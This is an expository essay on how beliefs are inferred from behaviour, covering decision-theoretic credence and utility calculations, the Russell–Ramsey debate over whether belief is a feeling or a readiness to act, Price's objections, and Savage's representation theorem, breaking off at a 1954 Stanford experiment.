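# How beliefs are ascribed from behaviour, and whether belief must be felt

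## What it is to ascribe a belief

To ascribe a belief to someone is to say that she takes something to be true. People do this all the time, usually on slight evidence. If a woman looks at the sky and takes an umbrella when she goes out, a neighbour who sees her may infer that she believes it will rain, even though she has told him nothing. Philosophers and economists have tried to make this kind of inference exact since the 1920s, when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out to measure beliefs through choices. Observers also infer beliefs from the behaviour of animals, infants and machines, which is much more controversial.

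"Belief" has a broad sense in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* defines it, roughly, as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Belief in this sense requires no faith or reflection, and the word doesn't suggest doubt, as "I believe so" often does in conversation. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers call what is believed a proposition. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can also take other attitudes to a proposition, so one person may believe that it will rain while another hopes that it will.

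### Belief and desire come together

The neighbour's reasoning has a gap. Taking an umbrella makes sense for someone who expects rain only if she also wants to stay dry. If she liked getting soaked, she would leave it at home. She also needs other beliefs, such as that umbrellas keep water off. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both made the general point in 1957. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the umbrella as its stock example: nobody seems able to specify what someone who expects rain will do without mentioning her other attitudes. This is usually called the holism of the mental.

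The neighbour would have the same problem if he started with her desires. To conclude from the umbrella that she wants to stay dry, he has to assume that she expects rain. But she may expect sunshine and be returning a borrowed umbrella. A single act is evidence for a belief and a desire together, and many different pairs would make the same act reasonable.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated a generalisation that connects beliefs and desires to action. If someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about, then other things being equal she will try to bring Q about. In his example, John wants rain and believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car, so he washes it. The belief is silly, but ascribing it to John requires only that his act be reasonable in light of it. The clause "other things being equal" is needed because fear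 of the dog next door might keep John indoors even if his beliefs and desires about rain stayed the same.

### The umbrella in numbers

Expecting rain and wanting to stay dry both come in degrees. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, puts numbers on them.

A credence is a degree of belief. It is usually measured on a scale from 0, absolute certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, absolute certainty that it is true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025, *Belief*). A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. Decision theorists now mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure, so giving one outcome a higher utility than another means only that the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will occur if she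 does the act. According to decision theory, a rational agent chooses an act with at least as much expected utility as any alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* contains a worked version of the umbrella case with these utilities:

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
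| She leaves it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

How confident in rain does she have to be before carrying the thing is worthwhile? Write $p$ for her credence in rain. Leaving the umbrella is worth $10(1-p)$, which drops below 5 once $p$ passes 0.5. More generally, let $D$ be the utility of walking dry and unencumbered, $C$ the utility of carrying the umbrella and $W$ the utility of getting wet. Taking the umbrella is the better act when

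$$p > \frac{D-C}{D-W}.$$

The break-even credence is how much worse carrying the umbrella is for her than a dry walk with free hands, divided by how much worse a soaking is for her than that same walk.

If the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the break-even credence rises to 4/6, or two thirds. At a credence of 0.6 she leaves the umbrella at home, because taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Two women can therefore have the same credence in rain and rank the outcomes alike, yet act differently. They can also act alike with different credences, since a woman with the first set of utilities and a credence of 0.55 takes her umbrella, and so does a woman with the second set and a credence of 0.9.

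A utility scale has to show how the gaps between outcomes compare in size. A ranking alone is not enough, because both sets of utilities in the example rank the outcomes the same way. The exact numbers are more than the theory needs, because adding the same amount to all three utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the break-even point.

If the neighbour assumes that she is choosing rationally, he can infer from the umbrella that her credence in rain is at or above her break-even point, but he does not know what that point is. If the umbrella is a light folding one, so that carrying it has a utility of 9, against 10 for staying dry with free hands and 0 for a soaking, she will take it at any credence above 0.1, and so may take it while thinking rain quite unlikely. In that case "she believes it will rain" is false of her, even though she has taken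 the umbrella and wants to stay dry.

Watching her for longer helps, up to a point. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes a person who generally brings an umbrella when the reported chance of rain is at least 50%, and concludes that this person finds carrying it only moderately burdensome compared with getting wet. More precisely, the formula implies that carrying it is half as bad for her as a soaking. But this inference assumes that her credences follow the forecast, so the observer has fixed her beliefs in advance and worked out only her desires. Inferring both from choices alone takes a cleverer arrangement of choices, which Ramsey devised.

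The folding umbrella example also shows that ordinary talk of belief does not match talk of credence exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls these full belief, which one either has or lacks, and partial belief, which comes in degrees. Philosophers have proposed several incompatible accounts of how the two are related. Mandelbaum and Ballarini mention one possibility, that fully believing something is having the highest possible credence in it. That looks too strict for everyday purposes, since hardly anyone would then believe a weather forecast.

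### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

By the time the woman reaches the bus stop, she is thinking about lunch, but she still believes that it will rain. Philosophers explain this by saying that a belief can be, or at least can involve, a disposition, which is a tendency to do or undergo something if certain conditions arise. Glass is brittle even while it sits on a shelf, and a runner can be a six-minute miler even while she is asleep. These descriptions are not about anything happening at the moment, but they are true only if there are some conditions under which the glass would break and some under which the runner would finish a mile in six minutes.

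A belief is occurrent while someone has it in mind, and standing or dispositional while she is thinking about something else. Some writers add tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would agree to if asked. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example is the belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. The term "occurrent belief" is slightly inaccurate if to believe something just is to have certain dispositions. The passing thought "it's going to rain" would then strictly be a manifestation of a belief rather than a belief, as a crack in a pane of glass is a manifestation of its brittleness.

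A disposition can be a tendency to undergo or feel something, as well as a tendency to move. Sugar tends to dissolve in tea, and someone who believes that the earth is flat might tend to feel surprised on seeing a photograph of it from space. The woman with the umbrella might feel surprised by a dry afternoon without showing it. A person can also know that something has a disposition without knowing what underlies it. A rubber band springs back because of its material, but someone who knows nothing about the material can find out that the band is elastic by pulling it.

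### Evidence, measurement, and what belief consists in

How can the neighbour tell that the woman believes it will rain? How strongly does she believe it? What about her makes it true that she believes it? People who write about belief often confuse these questions or treat an answer to one as if it settled another.

Those who think that belief is nothing more than a pattern in behaviour and those who think this view is badly wrong agree that patterns of behaviour are evidence of what people believe. That evidence can be thin. A Muscovite who privately thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had strong reason to show no sign of it. A better record of his behaviour would not by itself settle whether his silent disapproval was part of his believing, because that depends on what belief consists in.

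*The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, by Elliott, distinguishes two senses of "measuring" a belief. The first is finding a number by some procedure, such as watching how someone bets or giving her a questionnaire. The second, which is Elliott's subject, is explaining what that number represents. If Ramsey believes a proposition to degree 0.69, some will take the figure to represent the intensity of a feeling of confidence, and others his willingness to bet. Elliott thinks of degrees of belief as attitudes that can be active in a person without her being aware of them. The figure is partly a convention, since 69 or even 732.6 could represent the same degree of belief on a suitably constructed scale.

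Buchak reports a debate over whether an agent's preferences define her credences or are merely a way to discover them. The difference is easy to miss because theorists on either side might collect the same choices and arrive at the same figure. A doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever and as a measure of how high it is, without concluding that a fever is a column of mercury. Belief could be unlike fever in this respect, and there might be nothing more to a credence of 0.6 than the choices in which it shows. But that is a further claim, and it does not follow from the fact that choices are good evidence, or from the success of any measuring procedure.

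The same disagreement arises in decision theory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) distinguishes two readings of the theory. On the mentalistic reading, which philosophers typically adopt, credences and utilities are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic reading, which economists typically adopt, they merely represent an agent's preferences.

### Norm and description

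Suppose that the woman has the first set of utilities and a credence in rain of 0.95, and walks out without her umbrella. She has made a mistake if expected utility theory is a norm for how people ought to choose, but if it is a description of how people do choose, the theory is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility acknowledges that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, and adds that this leaves open how people should decide.

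Ascribing beliefs, which Buchak calls the interpretive use of decision theory, does not fit comfortably under either of the other two uses. The interpreter assumes that the agent is rational and asks which credences and utilities would make sense of her choices. If he applied this assumption strictly, he would have to say that on the day she forgot her umbrella she had stopped expecting rain or stopped minding it. Buchak proposes a looser method, in which the interpreter takes the agent's preferences as a whole, finds the nearest set that obeys the theory, and reads her beliefs and desires off that set. He can then treat the stray choice as a lapse due to carelessness, confusion or weakness of will.

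The proposal seems right about forgotten umbrellas, but Buchak points out that an interpreter who follows it will never find anyone whose beliefs are truly inconsistent, only people whose choices sometimes fail to match their consistent beliefs. She sketches some ways round this problem. One is to treat a person whose preferences cluster around two different ideals as being of two minds.

Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable when the aim is to describe people, and that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable when the aim is normative.

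### What the main positions hold

The main positions are answers to the question of what belief consists in. Applied to the woman and the rain, they come to this:

- Behaviourists hold that believing it will rain is having certain dispositions to observable behaviour, such as a tendency to reach for an umbrella, and nothing more.
- Functionalists hold that it is being in a state with the right typical causes and effects, one that the sight of dark clouds tends to bring about and that tends, along with a desire to stay dry, to lead to umbrella-taking.
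- Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett from 1971 onwards, hold that it is being someone whom the best interpretation of her behaviour and situation credits with that belief.
- Representationalists hold that it is having an inner representation, with the content that it will rain, which plays the right causal role in reasoning and action.
- On the felt-disposition account, which L. Jonathan Cohen defended from 1989, it is having a disposition to feel it true that it will rain when one considers the matter.

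Some of these views are compatible. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and Dennett combined functionalism with interpretationism. Others are intermediate. Liberal dispositionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief calls them, count private episodes, such as unspoken surprise or a feeling of confidence, alongside outward behaviour. Behaviourism and the felt-disposition account are harder to reconcile, although both treat belief as a disposition. For the behaviourist, a tendency to take the umbrella is part of believing in rain. For Cohen it is at most a sign of the belief, which someone could have without any tendency to act on it.

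## Belief as feeling or as readiness to act, 1921 to 1969

Two older ideas lie behind the dispute between behaviourists and those who think belief is felt. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (Suppes 2006) quotes a passage from 1739 in which David Hume wrote that the belief that accompanies memory and the senses is nothing but the vivacity of the perceptions they present. On this view, someone believes a thing when it strikes her mind with more force than something merely imagined would. Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, argued in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859) that the mark of belief is a readiness to act on it.

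### Russell's case for a feeling

Bertrand Russell sided with Hume in the twelfth lecture of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He began by separating believing from the content of the belief. Someone may expect an egg for breakfast, remember one, want one, or just entertain the idea. The content is the same in each case, so something else must make a state a belief.

Bain held that belief is a readiness to act. Russell considered a related theory, that a person believes a content when it causes her to make voluntary movements. She may have the same images when a friend asks her to imagine a tiger loose in the street as when the friend warns her about a real one, but she is likely to run only after the warning. Russell thought this theory was harder to refute than it looks, but raised two objections to it.

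The first objection is that people often believe things without acting on them. The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold leads to movements when someone writes it down in an examination, and Russell imagined it stopping him from buying his ticket after he was invited to become King of Georgia. But a person can also recall the execution, and believe in it while recalling it, without making any voluntary movement. Russell had deliberately set standing beliefs aside because he wanted to analyse occurrent ones.

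The second objection is more theoretical. Believing something and merely considering it have different effects. If the two states were otherwise exactly alike, their effects would be too. So there must be some further difference between them, which a definition that mentions only effects leaves out.

Russell held that a feeling distinguishes believing something from merely considering it. Suppose someone believes, in images and without words, that it will rain. She imagines the look of the rain, the wetness and the patter of drops, and a feeling of expectation attaches to these images. If a feeling of memory attached to them instead, she would believe that it had been raining. Russell recognised a third feeling, which he called bare assent, for beliefs such as that rain occurs. He did not claim he could analyse any of the three. He added that the feeling must be directed at the content, since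 a person can remember one thing while merely considering another, and the feeling of memory then attaches only to the first.

Russell's most striking evidence came from William James, who had reported that people intoxicated with nitrous oxide may feel overwhelming conviction without being able to say what they are convinced of. If the reports are right, a feeling of conviction exists and can occur without any particular content, but they do not show that every belief involves such a feeling. Russell also counted as beliefs many expectations that people do not notice until they turn out to be wrong, as when a man sips what he takes to be beer and finds that it is cold tea. The man must have expected beer, because he is surprised, but it is hard to point to a feeling he had about it before he drank.

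### Ramsey's reply

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, took up the question because he needed to measure degrees of belief. He wanted to treat probability theory as a logic of partial belief, and he thought such a logic would be meaningless if nobody could say what it is to believe something to two thirds of certainty. He sympathised with Bain's view. According to Gerrard, in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, Ramsey had adopted Charles Peirce's pragmatist philosophy and a dispositional theory of belief from 1924 onwards.

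Ramsey saw two ways to begin. One was to define the degree of a belief as the intensity of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. He thought this inconvenient, because feelings are hard to put numbers on, and also plainly false. The beliefs people hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." For example, a woman walking across her own kitchen is about as sure as she can be that the floor will hold, but she has no feeling of conviction about it.

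Ramsey's other option was to say that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Russell had objected to this kind of view, but Ramsey thought his first objection missed the point, because the claim is only that a belief would lead to action in suitable circumstances. A lump of arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. The reply works well for standing beliefs, which were the ones Ramsey wanted to measure. He rarely thought about his belief that the earth is round, for example, but it would guide him whenever it was relevant. The reply answers Russell less directly, since Russell was asking what happens in someone at the moment when she believes.

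He conceded the second objection, writing that it is "perfectly true" that if beliefs and other ideas differ in their effects, they must also differ in some other way. But he argued that this other difference may be unknown, or known only vaguely, while the difference in effects is easy to observe and is the one that matters. Physicists had been in the same position with electricity. They found that a wire joining plates of zinc and copper in acid deflected a nearby magnetic needle, and they used the size of the deflection to say how large the current was, though they could only conjecture what the current was.

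Suppes thinks that this comparison with electric current should have made Ramsey less comfortable. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading nineteenth-century physicist of electricity, accepted that nobody yet knew what a current was, but he thought a complete theory would have to explain it. Suppes concludes that an account of belief that covers only its effects is scientifically unsatisfactory, and he complains that Ramsey is too casual about how people distinguish beliefs from products of the imagination. This seems fair if the aim is to say what belief is, but a physicist can use a needle to measure a current without knowing what a current is.

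Ramsey also limited his argument against feeling to degrees of belief. He allowed that the difference between believing and not believing might well lie in the presence or absence of feelings that a person can detect by introspection. But he could not find any such feeling that grew stronger as he believed something more firmly. Russell could have accepted all of this and still held that a feeling distinguishes believing something from merely considering it.

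### If introspection could measure belief

Ramsey suspected that when people judge how strongly they believe something, they are often really judging how they would act in hypothetical circumstances. This was his answer to the objection that people know how strongly they believe things, and could know this only by measuring their beliefs through introspection. An opponent might reply that people can know how they would act only by noticing the feeling that would make them act that way. But whatever causes the readiness to act might also produce a correct opinion about that readiness, without ever becoming conscious.

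He then argued that even if he was wrong about all this and introspection could measure belief, it would be the wrong measurement for a theory of probability, which is concerned with belief as a basis of action. The only units for sensations, he thought, are just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person can detect. On the probability scale, the step from 1/3 to 1/2 equals the step from 2/3 to 5/6, but there is no reason to expect a person to go through the same number of just-noticeable changes of feeling in each. By contrast, a credence of 1/3 is clearly connected with a bet at odds of 2 to 1. He added that intensities of feeling may vary a good deal between individuals, and are of practical interest only as possible causes of the readiness to act.

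Suppes objects that in 1921 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a sophisticated theory of how to measure sensations by thresholds, and that Ramsey dismissed the whole approach without mentioning Wiener's theory. This weakens the complaint that feelings are hard to measure numerically. But a good scale for the intensity of a feeling might still not match the scale of probability, and the point about 1/3 and 1/2 depends only on that possible mismatch.

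Ramsey defended the idea of measuring what a person would do, as well as what she does, against those who said nobody could. He replied that physicists do this kind of thing constantly. The electric intensity at a point, for example, is the force that would act on a unit charge if someone put one there.

### The traveller at the crossroads

The traditional way to measure a belief is to offer the person a bet and find the lowest odds she will take. Ramsey thought this fundamentally sound but inexact, partly because an extra pound is worth less to someone the more pounds she has. Suppose a woman's credence that a horse will win is 2/3. A bet in which she risks £2,000 to gain £1,000 is fair in money, but if the loss would hurt her more than twice as much as the gain would please her, she will refuse it, and an observer may conclude that she is less confident than she is. Small stakes reduce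 this problem, but people may not take them seriously. Whether someone enjoys or hates the excitement of betting can also affect which bets she accepts. The offer of a bet may also change her opinion, as putting a charge in an electric field can disturb the field.

So he looked for a method that would apply to action in general. He assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want, and that when they are uncertain they follow what he called mathematical expectation, which decision theorists now call expected utility. If some good depends on whether a proposition is true, the person multiplies the good's value by a fraction, and that fraction is her degree of belief in the proposition. Someone who believes a proposition to degree 3/4 therefore acts as she would choose to act if she had to do the same thing four times and the proposition were true on three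 of those occasions.

Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who does not know the way but rather thinks that one of the two roads is right. He sets off along it and sees someone half a mile away across the fields. Whether he goes over to ask depends on how tiresome the detour is, how bad it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how confident he is. The more confident he is, the less far he will go to check. Ramsey proposed measuring the traveller's confidence by how far he would go to ask.

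Let $p$ be the traveller's credence that he is on the right road. Let $r$ be the utility of reaching the right destination, $w$ the utility of reaching the wrong one, and $f(x)$ the cost to him of walking $x$ yards to ask. Asking always puts him right. Now imagine $n$ such journeys, with the traveller on the right road in $np$ of them. If he never asks, his total is

$$npr + n(1-p)w = nw + np(r-w).$$

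If he asks every time, he always arrives at the right place and always pays for the detour, so his total is

$$nr - nf(x).$$

Dividing both by $n$ and comparing them, asking is better when

$$f(x) < (r-w)(1-p).$$

The right-hand side is what he stands to lose by going wrong, multiplied by his credence that he is going wrong. Let $d$ be the greatest distance that he would be willing to walk. At that distance the two sides are equal, so $f(d) = (r-w)(1-p)$, and therefore

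$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r-w}.$$

Suppose reaching the right destination is worth 10 to the traveller, reaching the wrong one is worth 0, and the longest detour he would accept to ask the way reduces the value of his trip by 2. His credence that he is on the right road is then 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. At that credence, going straight on is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as asking, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If the longest detour he would accept reduced the value by 5, his credence would be only 0.5, and if he would accept no detour at all, he would be certain of his road.

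The umbrella formula applies here too. Asking for directions, like carrying an umbrella, is a small, certain inconvenience that protects someone against a larger, uncertain one. But the detour can be of any length, which allows a more exact measurement. From the umbrella, the neighbour could infer only a lower limit on the woman's credence in rain. If he already knew her utilities and could find out exactly how much trouble she would go to before she preferred to risk a soaking, he could work out the credence itself.

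### How to find the utilities as well

That proviso is hard to meet, because an observer can't see utilities either. Ramsey's solution was to find one proposition in which the person's credence can be discovered without knowing any utilities, and to use it to build the utility scale. The observer can then use the scale to work out all the person's other credences.

Suppose an experimenter can offer the woman with the umbrella any outcome and make it depend on a coin toss. She prefers a dry walk to a soaking. He offers her a choice of two bets. The first gives her a dry walk if the coin lands heads and a soaking if it lands tails, and the second swaps the two outcomes. If she thought heads more likely, she would choose the first bet. If she doesn't care which bet she gets, her credence in heads is 1/2. This inference doesn't require numbers for how much she likes dry walks or dislikes soakings.

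The experimenter can now compare the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose she is equally happy with the certainty of carrying an umbrella and with a toss of the coin for either a dry walk with free hands or a soaking. Since each result of the toss has a credence of 1/2, carrying the umbrella must be exactly halfway in value between the other two. If he puts the soaking at 0 and the dry walk with free hands at 10, which he may do because the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, carrying the umbrella comes to 5. More generally, the gap in utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D if she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", because then

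$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(C),$$

from which it follows that $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$.

Finally he measures her credence in rain. He looks for an outcome that she would accept for certain in place of going out with no umbrella and taking her chances. If that outcome has a utility of 4, her credence that it will stay dry is (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.4, and her credence in rain is 0.6. In general, if she is indifferent between A for certain and an option that gives her B if a proposition is true and C if it is false, her credence in the proposition is

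$$\frac{u(A)-u(C)}{u(B)-u(C)}.$$

She must not care how the coin lands for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter had instead used the proposition that her team won last night, and that after a win she would be too cheerful to mind getting wet. She would then choose to get soaked if the team had won and have a dry walk if it had lost, even if she thought the two results equally likely. The experimenter would wrongly infer that she expected a defeat. Ramsey therefore required a proposition that is "ethically neutral", meaning that two possible worlds which differ only in whether it is true always have equal value to her. The word "ethically" is misleading, because Ramsey was talking only about what a person wants.

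It is doubtful that there are any such propositions. Ramsey took it as an axiom that there is one with a credence of 1/2, and Suppes notes that Ramsey gave no sustained argument for this. In *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) sees good reasons to think there are none, and gives proofs in the same style that don't need them. He also discusses the problem that, to make his offers, Ramsey's experimenter has to convince his subject that he has the powers of the Almighty, which would surely change her beliefs before he had measured them. Ramsey had made the same objection to betting. One remedy, which Elliott takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley, is to ask her to choose as if the options were really available.

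Ramsey derived the basic laws of probability from his axioms, for instance that a person's credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. She would give up 6 units of value for a bet that returns 10 if it rains, and another 6 for a bet that returns 10 if it doesn't, so she would lose 2 units whether or not it rained. Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for partial belief, as the laws of formal logic are for full belief. They don't determine what her credence in rain should be. He said that he had not worked out the mathematics in detail, and others later gave full proofs that suitable preferences yield credences.

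### A false theory that is still useful

Ramsey's construction assumes that desires and opinions completely determine what people do, a theory he described as "now universally discarded". He still thought it fairly close to the truth about deliberate behaviour, especially in professional life, and believed that people could go on using it profitably, as they do Newtonian mechanics, despite knowing it to be false. He knew that psychologists might try to save the theory by crediting people with unconscious desires and opinions, but he declined to judge how far this would work.

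Ramsey also compared degrees of belief to the time between two events. Physicists assumed that every proper way of measuring this interval would give the same answer, until Einstein showed otherwise. Ramsey thought that degrees of belief likewise have no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure them, though for many purposes the differences between methods are too small to matter. This could suggest that a credence is just the result of a measuring procedure. Elliott sees sympathy for that idea in Ramsey's paper, but also an early form of functionalism. The functionalist reading fits the remarks about electricity better, because Ramsey's point there was that a current may have a nature of its own that the needle does not reveal.

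In *Probability and Partial Belief*, written in 1929, shortly before he died at the age of 26, Ramsey said that his earlier paper had been wrong to treat partial belief as something in the mind for psychologists to define and measure. He now thought that this sort of psychology went only a very little way and would be unacceptable in a developed science. He proposed to treat the probabilities instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The crossroads calculation stays the same, but its result is now the number the traveller would need for his choices to be consistent, rather than a measurement of some quantity in his mind. Ramsey had given up some of the earlier paper's claim to have found out how strongly people believe things, though he had not gone back to measuring feelings.

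### Braithwaite's theory and Price's objections

R. B. Braithwaite, the Cambridge philosopher who edited Ramsey's papers, applied the idea of a readiness to act to belief itself, not only to degrees of belief. In "The Nature of Believing" (1932–33) he argued that someone believes a proposition if she entertains it and is disposed to act as if it were true. H. H. Price examined this theory in his Gifford lectures, published as *Belief* in 1969. Price says in *The Dispositional Analysis* that Braithwaite made two concessions to the opposing view. He allowed that a person can be said to be believing something at a particular moment, if she is thinking of it and has the disposition. He also allowed that people sometimes have feelings of belief, though not when they are completely convinced. Price criticised a version of the theory without these concessions, and noted that Braithwaite's views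 had since changed a great deal.

His first difficulty was with the words "as if it were true". If they mean "as someone would who believed it", the definition is circular. If they mean "as would suit the facts if it were true", they often make no difference. Most people who believe that Vladivostok is a large town would be doing what they are doing now if it were a village. Counting only occasions when the proposition is relevant does not help, because a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one at breakfast if he takes it for a mushroom. The definition would have to require that he believe the proposition is relevant, which would make it circular again.

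Price found a solution in another paper of Ramsey's, "General Propositions and Causality". When a person comes to believe something, she adds it to her stock of premisses, which she may combine with others when working out what to do. Someone who believes that the bus will be crowded may set off early, take her bicycle or ask a motorist for a lift. The belief isn't tied to any single action, but she takes account of it in each case.

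Price thought that even with this repair, it is risky to infer what people believe from what they do. A man who says that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture might strike a match in a cellar that smells of gas. He may never have believed what he said, but he may also have believed it and wanted to blow the house up for the insurance, had a cold and not recognised the smell, or lost his head. King Canute ordered the tide to go back, as a man who thought he ruled the sea might do, but he did it because he knew he didn't and wanted to prove his courtiers wrong.

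None of these cases does much damage to Ramsey's theory. He inferred beliefs from actions and desires together, so the insurance money and Canute's wish to refute his courtiers enter the calculation as utilities. The toadstool causes no trouble for his measurement because he uses options of the form "this outcome if the proposition is true, that one if it is false", so the subject knows exactly how the proposition is relevant. Elliott reads Ramsey as needing expected utility theory to hold only for preferences that someone forms after reflection, when sober and not under duress, which would exclude people who lose their heads. This restriction protects the theory, but it also excludes much of what people do, including the match in the cellar.

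In his next lecture, *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, Price argued that belief shows itself in many ways besides action. It can show itself in inaction, as when a passenger leaves the map unopened on his knees because he thinks the car is on the right road. Ramsey's account allows for this, since his traveller shows his confidence by not crossing the field. Belief also shows itself in inference, and here Price could draw on the stock of premisses. A person may use a belief to reach a further conclusion about the world without having any decision to make. Ramsey could reply that the conclusion would affect what she did if it ever became relevant, just as arsenic would kill anyone who ate it. But she has already used the belief before then, and a theory that mentions only readiness to act does not describe that use.

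Emotion is harder to accommodate. Someone who hopes that her side will win must think that a win is possible and would be good, and she stops hoping once she is sure of it. Surprise is even more closely connected with belief. Price held that a person's surprise when a proposition turns out false is about the strongest evidence there can be that she believed it, and that the degree of her surprise is about the strongest evidence of how firmly she believed it. Someone who thinks a colleague has gone away for the weekend will be a little surprised to see a light in his window on Saturday evening, even if she has no dealings with him and no reason to act.

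Price's appeal to surprise falls well short of Ramsey's method as a way to measure belief. It can show that one belief is firmer than another, but nobody has a unit of surprise, and nothing in Price's account makes a credence of 0.8 twice as great as one of 0.4. It is much stronger as an objection to the view that belief is only a readiness to act. Suppose two people would make all the same choices, but only one of them would be astonished to learn that the proposition was false. It would be odd to insist that they believed it in exactly the same way. Ramsey could agree, since he had allowed that feelings might distinguish believing from not believing, but Braithwaite's theory in its pure form does not allow for any difference between their beliefs.

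The Oxford philosopher William Kneale had denied that confidence is itself a feeling, on grounds much like Ramsey's remark about what people take for granted. Nobody, he argued, has a supremely intense feeling on realising that 2 + 2 = 4. He suggested that to feel confident is just to be free of serious doubt, as to feel tranquil is to be free of unease. Price replied that absence of doubt is not enough, because someone who has never heard of the Norfolk village of Great Snoring has no doubts about where it is, and no beliefs about it either. He also denied that firmer belief is simply less doubt. He had weaker doubts about anyone ever visiting Neptune than about anyone visiting Sirius, but he did not believe that either would happen. Something positive has to outweigh the doubt, and he thought it was confidence.

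His examples show that less doubt is not the same as more belief, but the difference could equally be a feeling or a greater readiness to act. They also suggest a better form of the feeling theory than the one Ramsey attacked. Ramsey had looked for a feeling whose intensity matched the strength of a belief, and had found none in the things he took for granted. L. Jonathan Cohen's later account requires only that a person would feel the proposition to be true if she considered it. The woman crossing her kitchen might well pass that test, even though she has no feeling about the floor at the time and might have only a very faint one when asked.

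## What choices reveal about beliefs, from 1954

Ramsey had outlined a way to recover a person's credences from her preferences. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a complete proof of a similar result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His result, known as a representation theorem, shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility.

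### Savage's theorem

Savage described a choice in terms of states, consequences and acts. States are the ways the world might turn out, such as rain or no rain. Consequences are what might happen to the agent, such as a soaking. An act assigns a consequence to each state, so leaving the umbrella at home assigns a soaking to rain and a dry walk to no rain. Savage assumed that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including many that nobody will ever offer her. For example, each consequence has a constant act that produces it in every state.

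He then required her preferences to meet several conditions. In plain words, the main ones are these:

- She can rank any two acts, perhaps as equally good, and her rankings never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some states, her preference between them does not depend on what that shared consequence is.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it whichever state she is in, leaving aside states that make no difference to any of her choices.
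- If she would rather bet on rain than on a home win for a prize of £10, she would also rather bet on rain for any other prize she wants.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing what either act produces in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

She must also prefer at least one option to another, and some infinite cases require a further technical condition. Savage motivated the second and third conditions with an informal idea, the sure-thing principle, which *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) analyses. Savage's example was a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The man would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result.

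Ramsey had found utilities first and used them to work out credences, whereas Savage started with credences. If a woman would rather win £10 if it rains than win £10 if the home team wins, she thinks rain is more likely. To turn this ranking into numbers, the observer can compare rain with sequences of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose she thinks they are all equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on any set of 615 than on rain, her credence in rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.6. More tosses would narrow the range.

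Savage proved that if her preferences meet all the conditions, there is a probability function $p$ over the states and a utility function $u$ over the consequences such that she likes act $f$ at least as much as act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\geq\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

This is the version for finitely many states, which is easier to read, although Savage's own theorem requires infinitely many.

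He also proved that $p$ is unique. No other probability function would give the same ranking of acts if the observer ranks them by expected utility and each consequence has the same utility in every state. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as a temperature scale is. Neither result excludes representations of other forms, in which a consequence's utility varies between states or the agent follows a rule other than maximizing expected utility.

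### The Stanford experiment

*Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) reported a laboratory test, completed in the first half of 1954, of whether real people have preferences of this kind. Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes were philosophers, and Sidney Siegel was a psychologist. Davidson later extended the method to the meanings of what people say. A 1957 book, *Decision Making*, presented the experimental work together with the theory.

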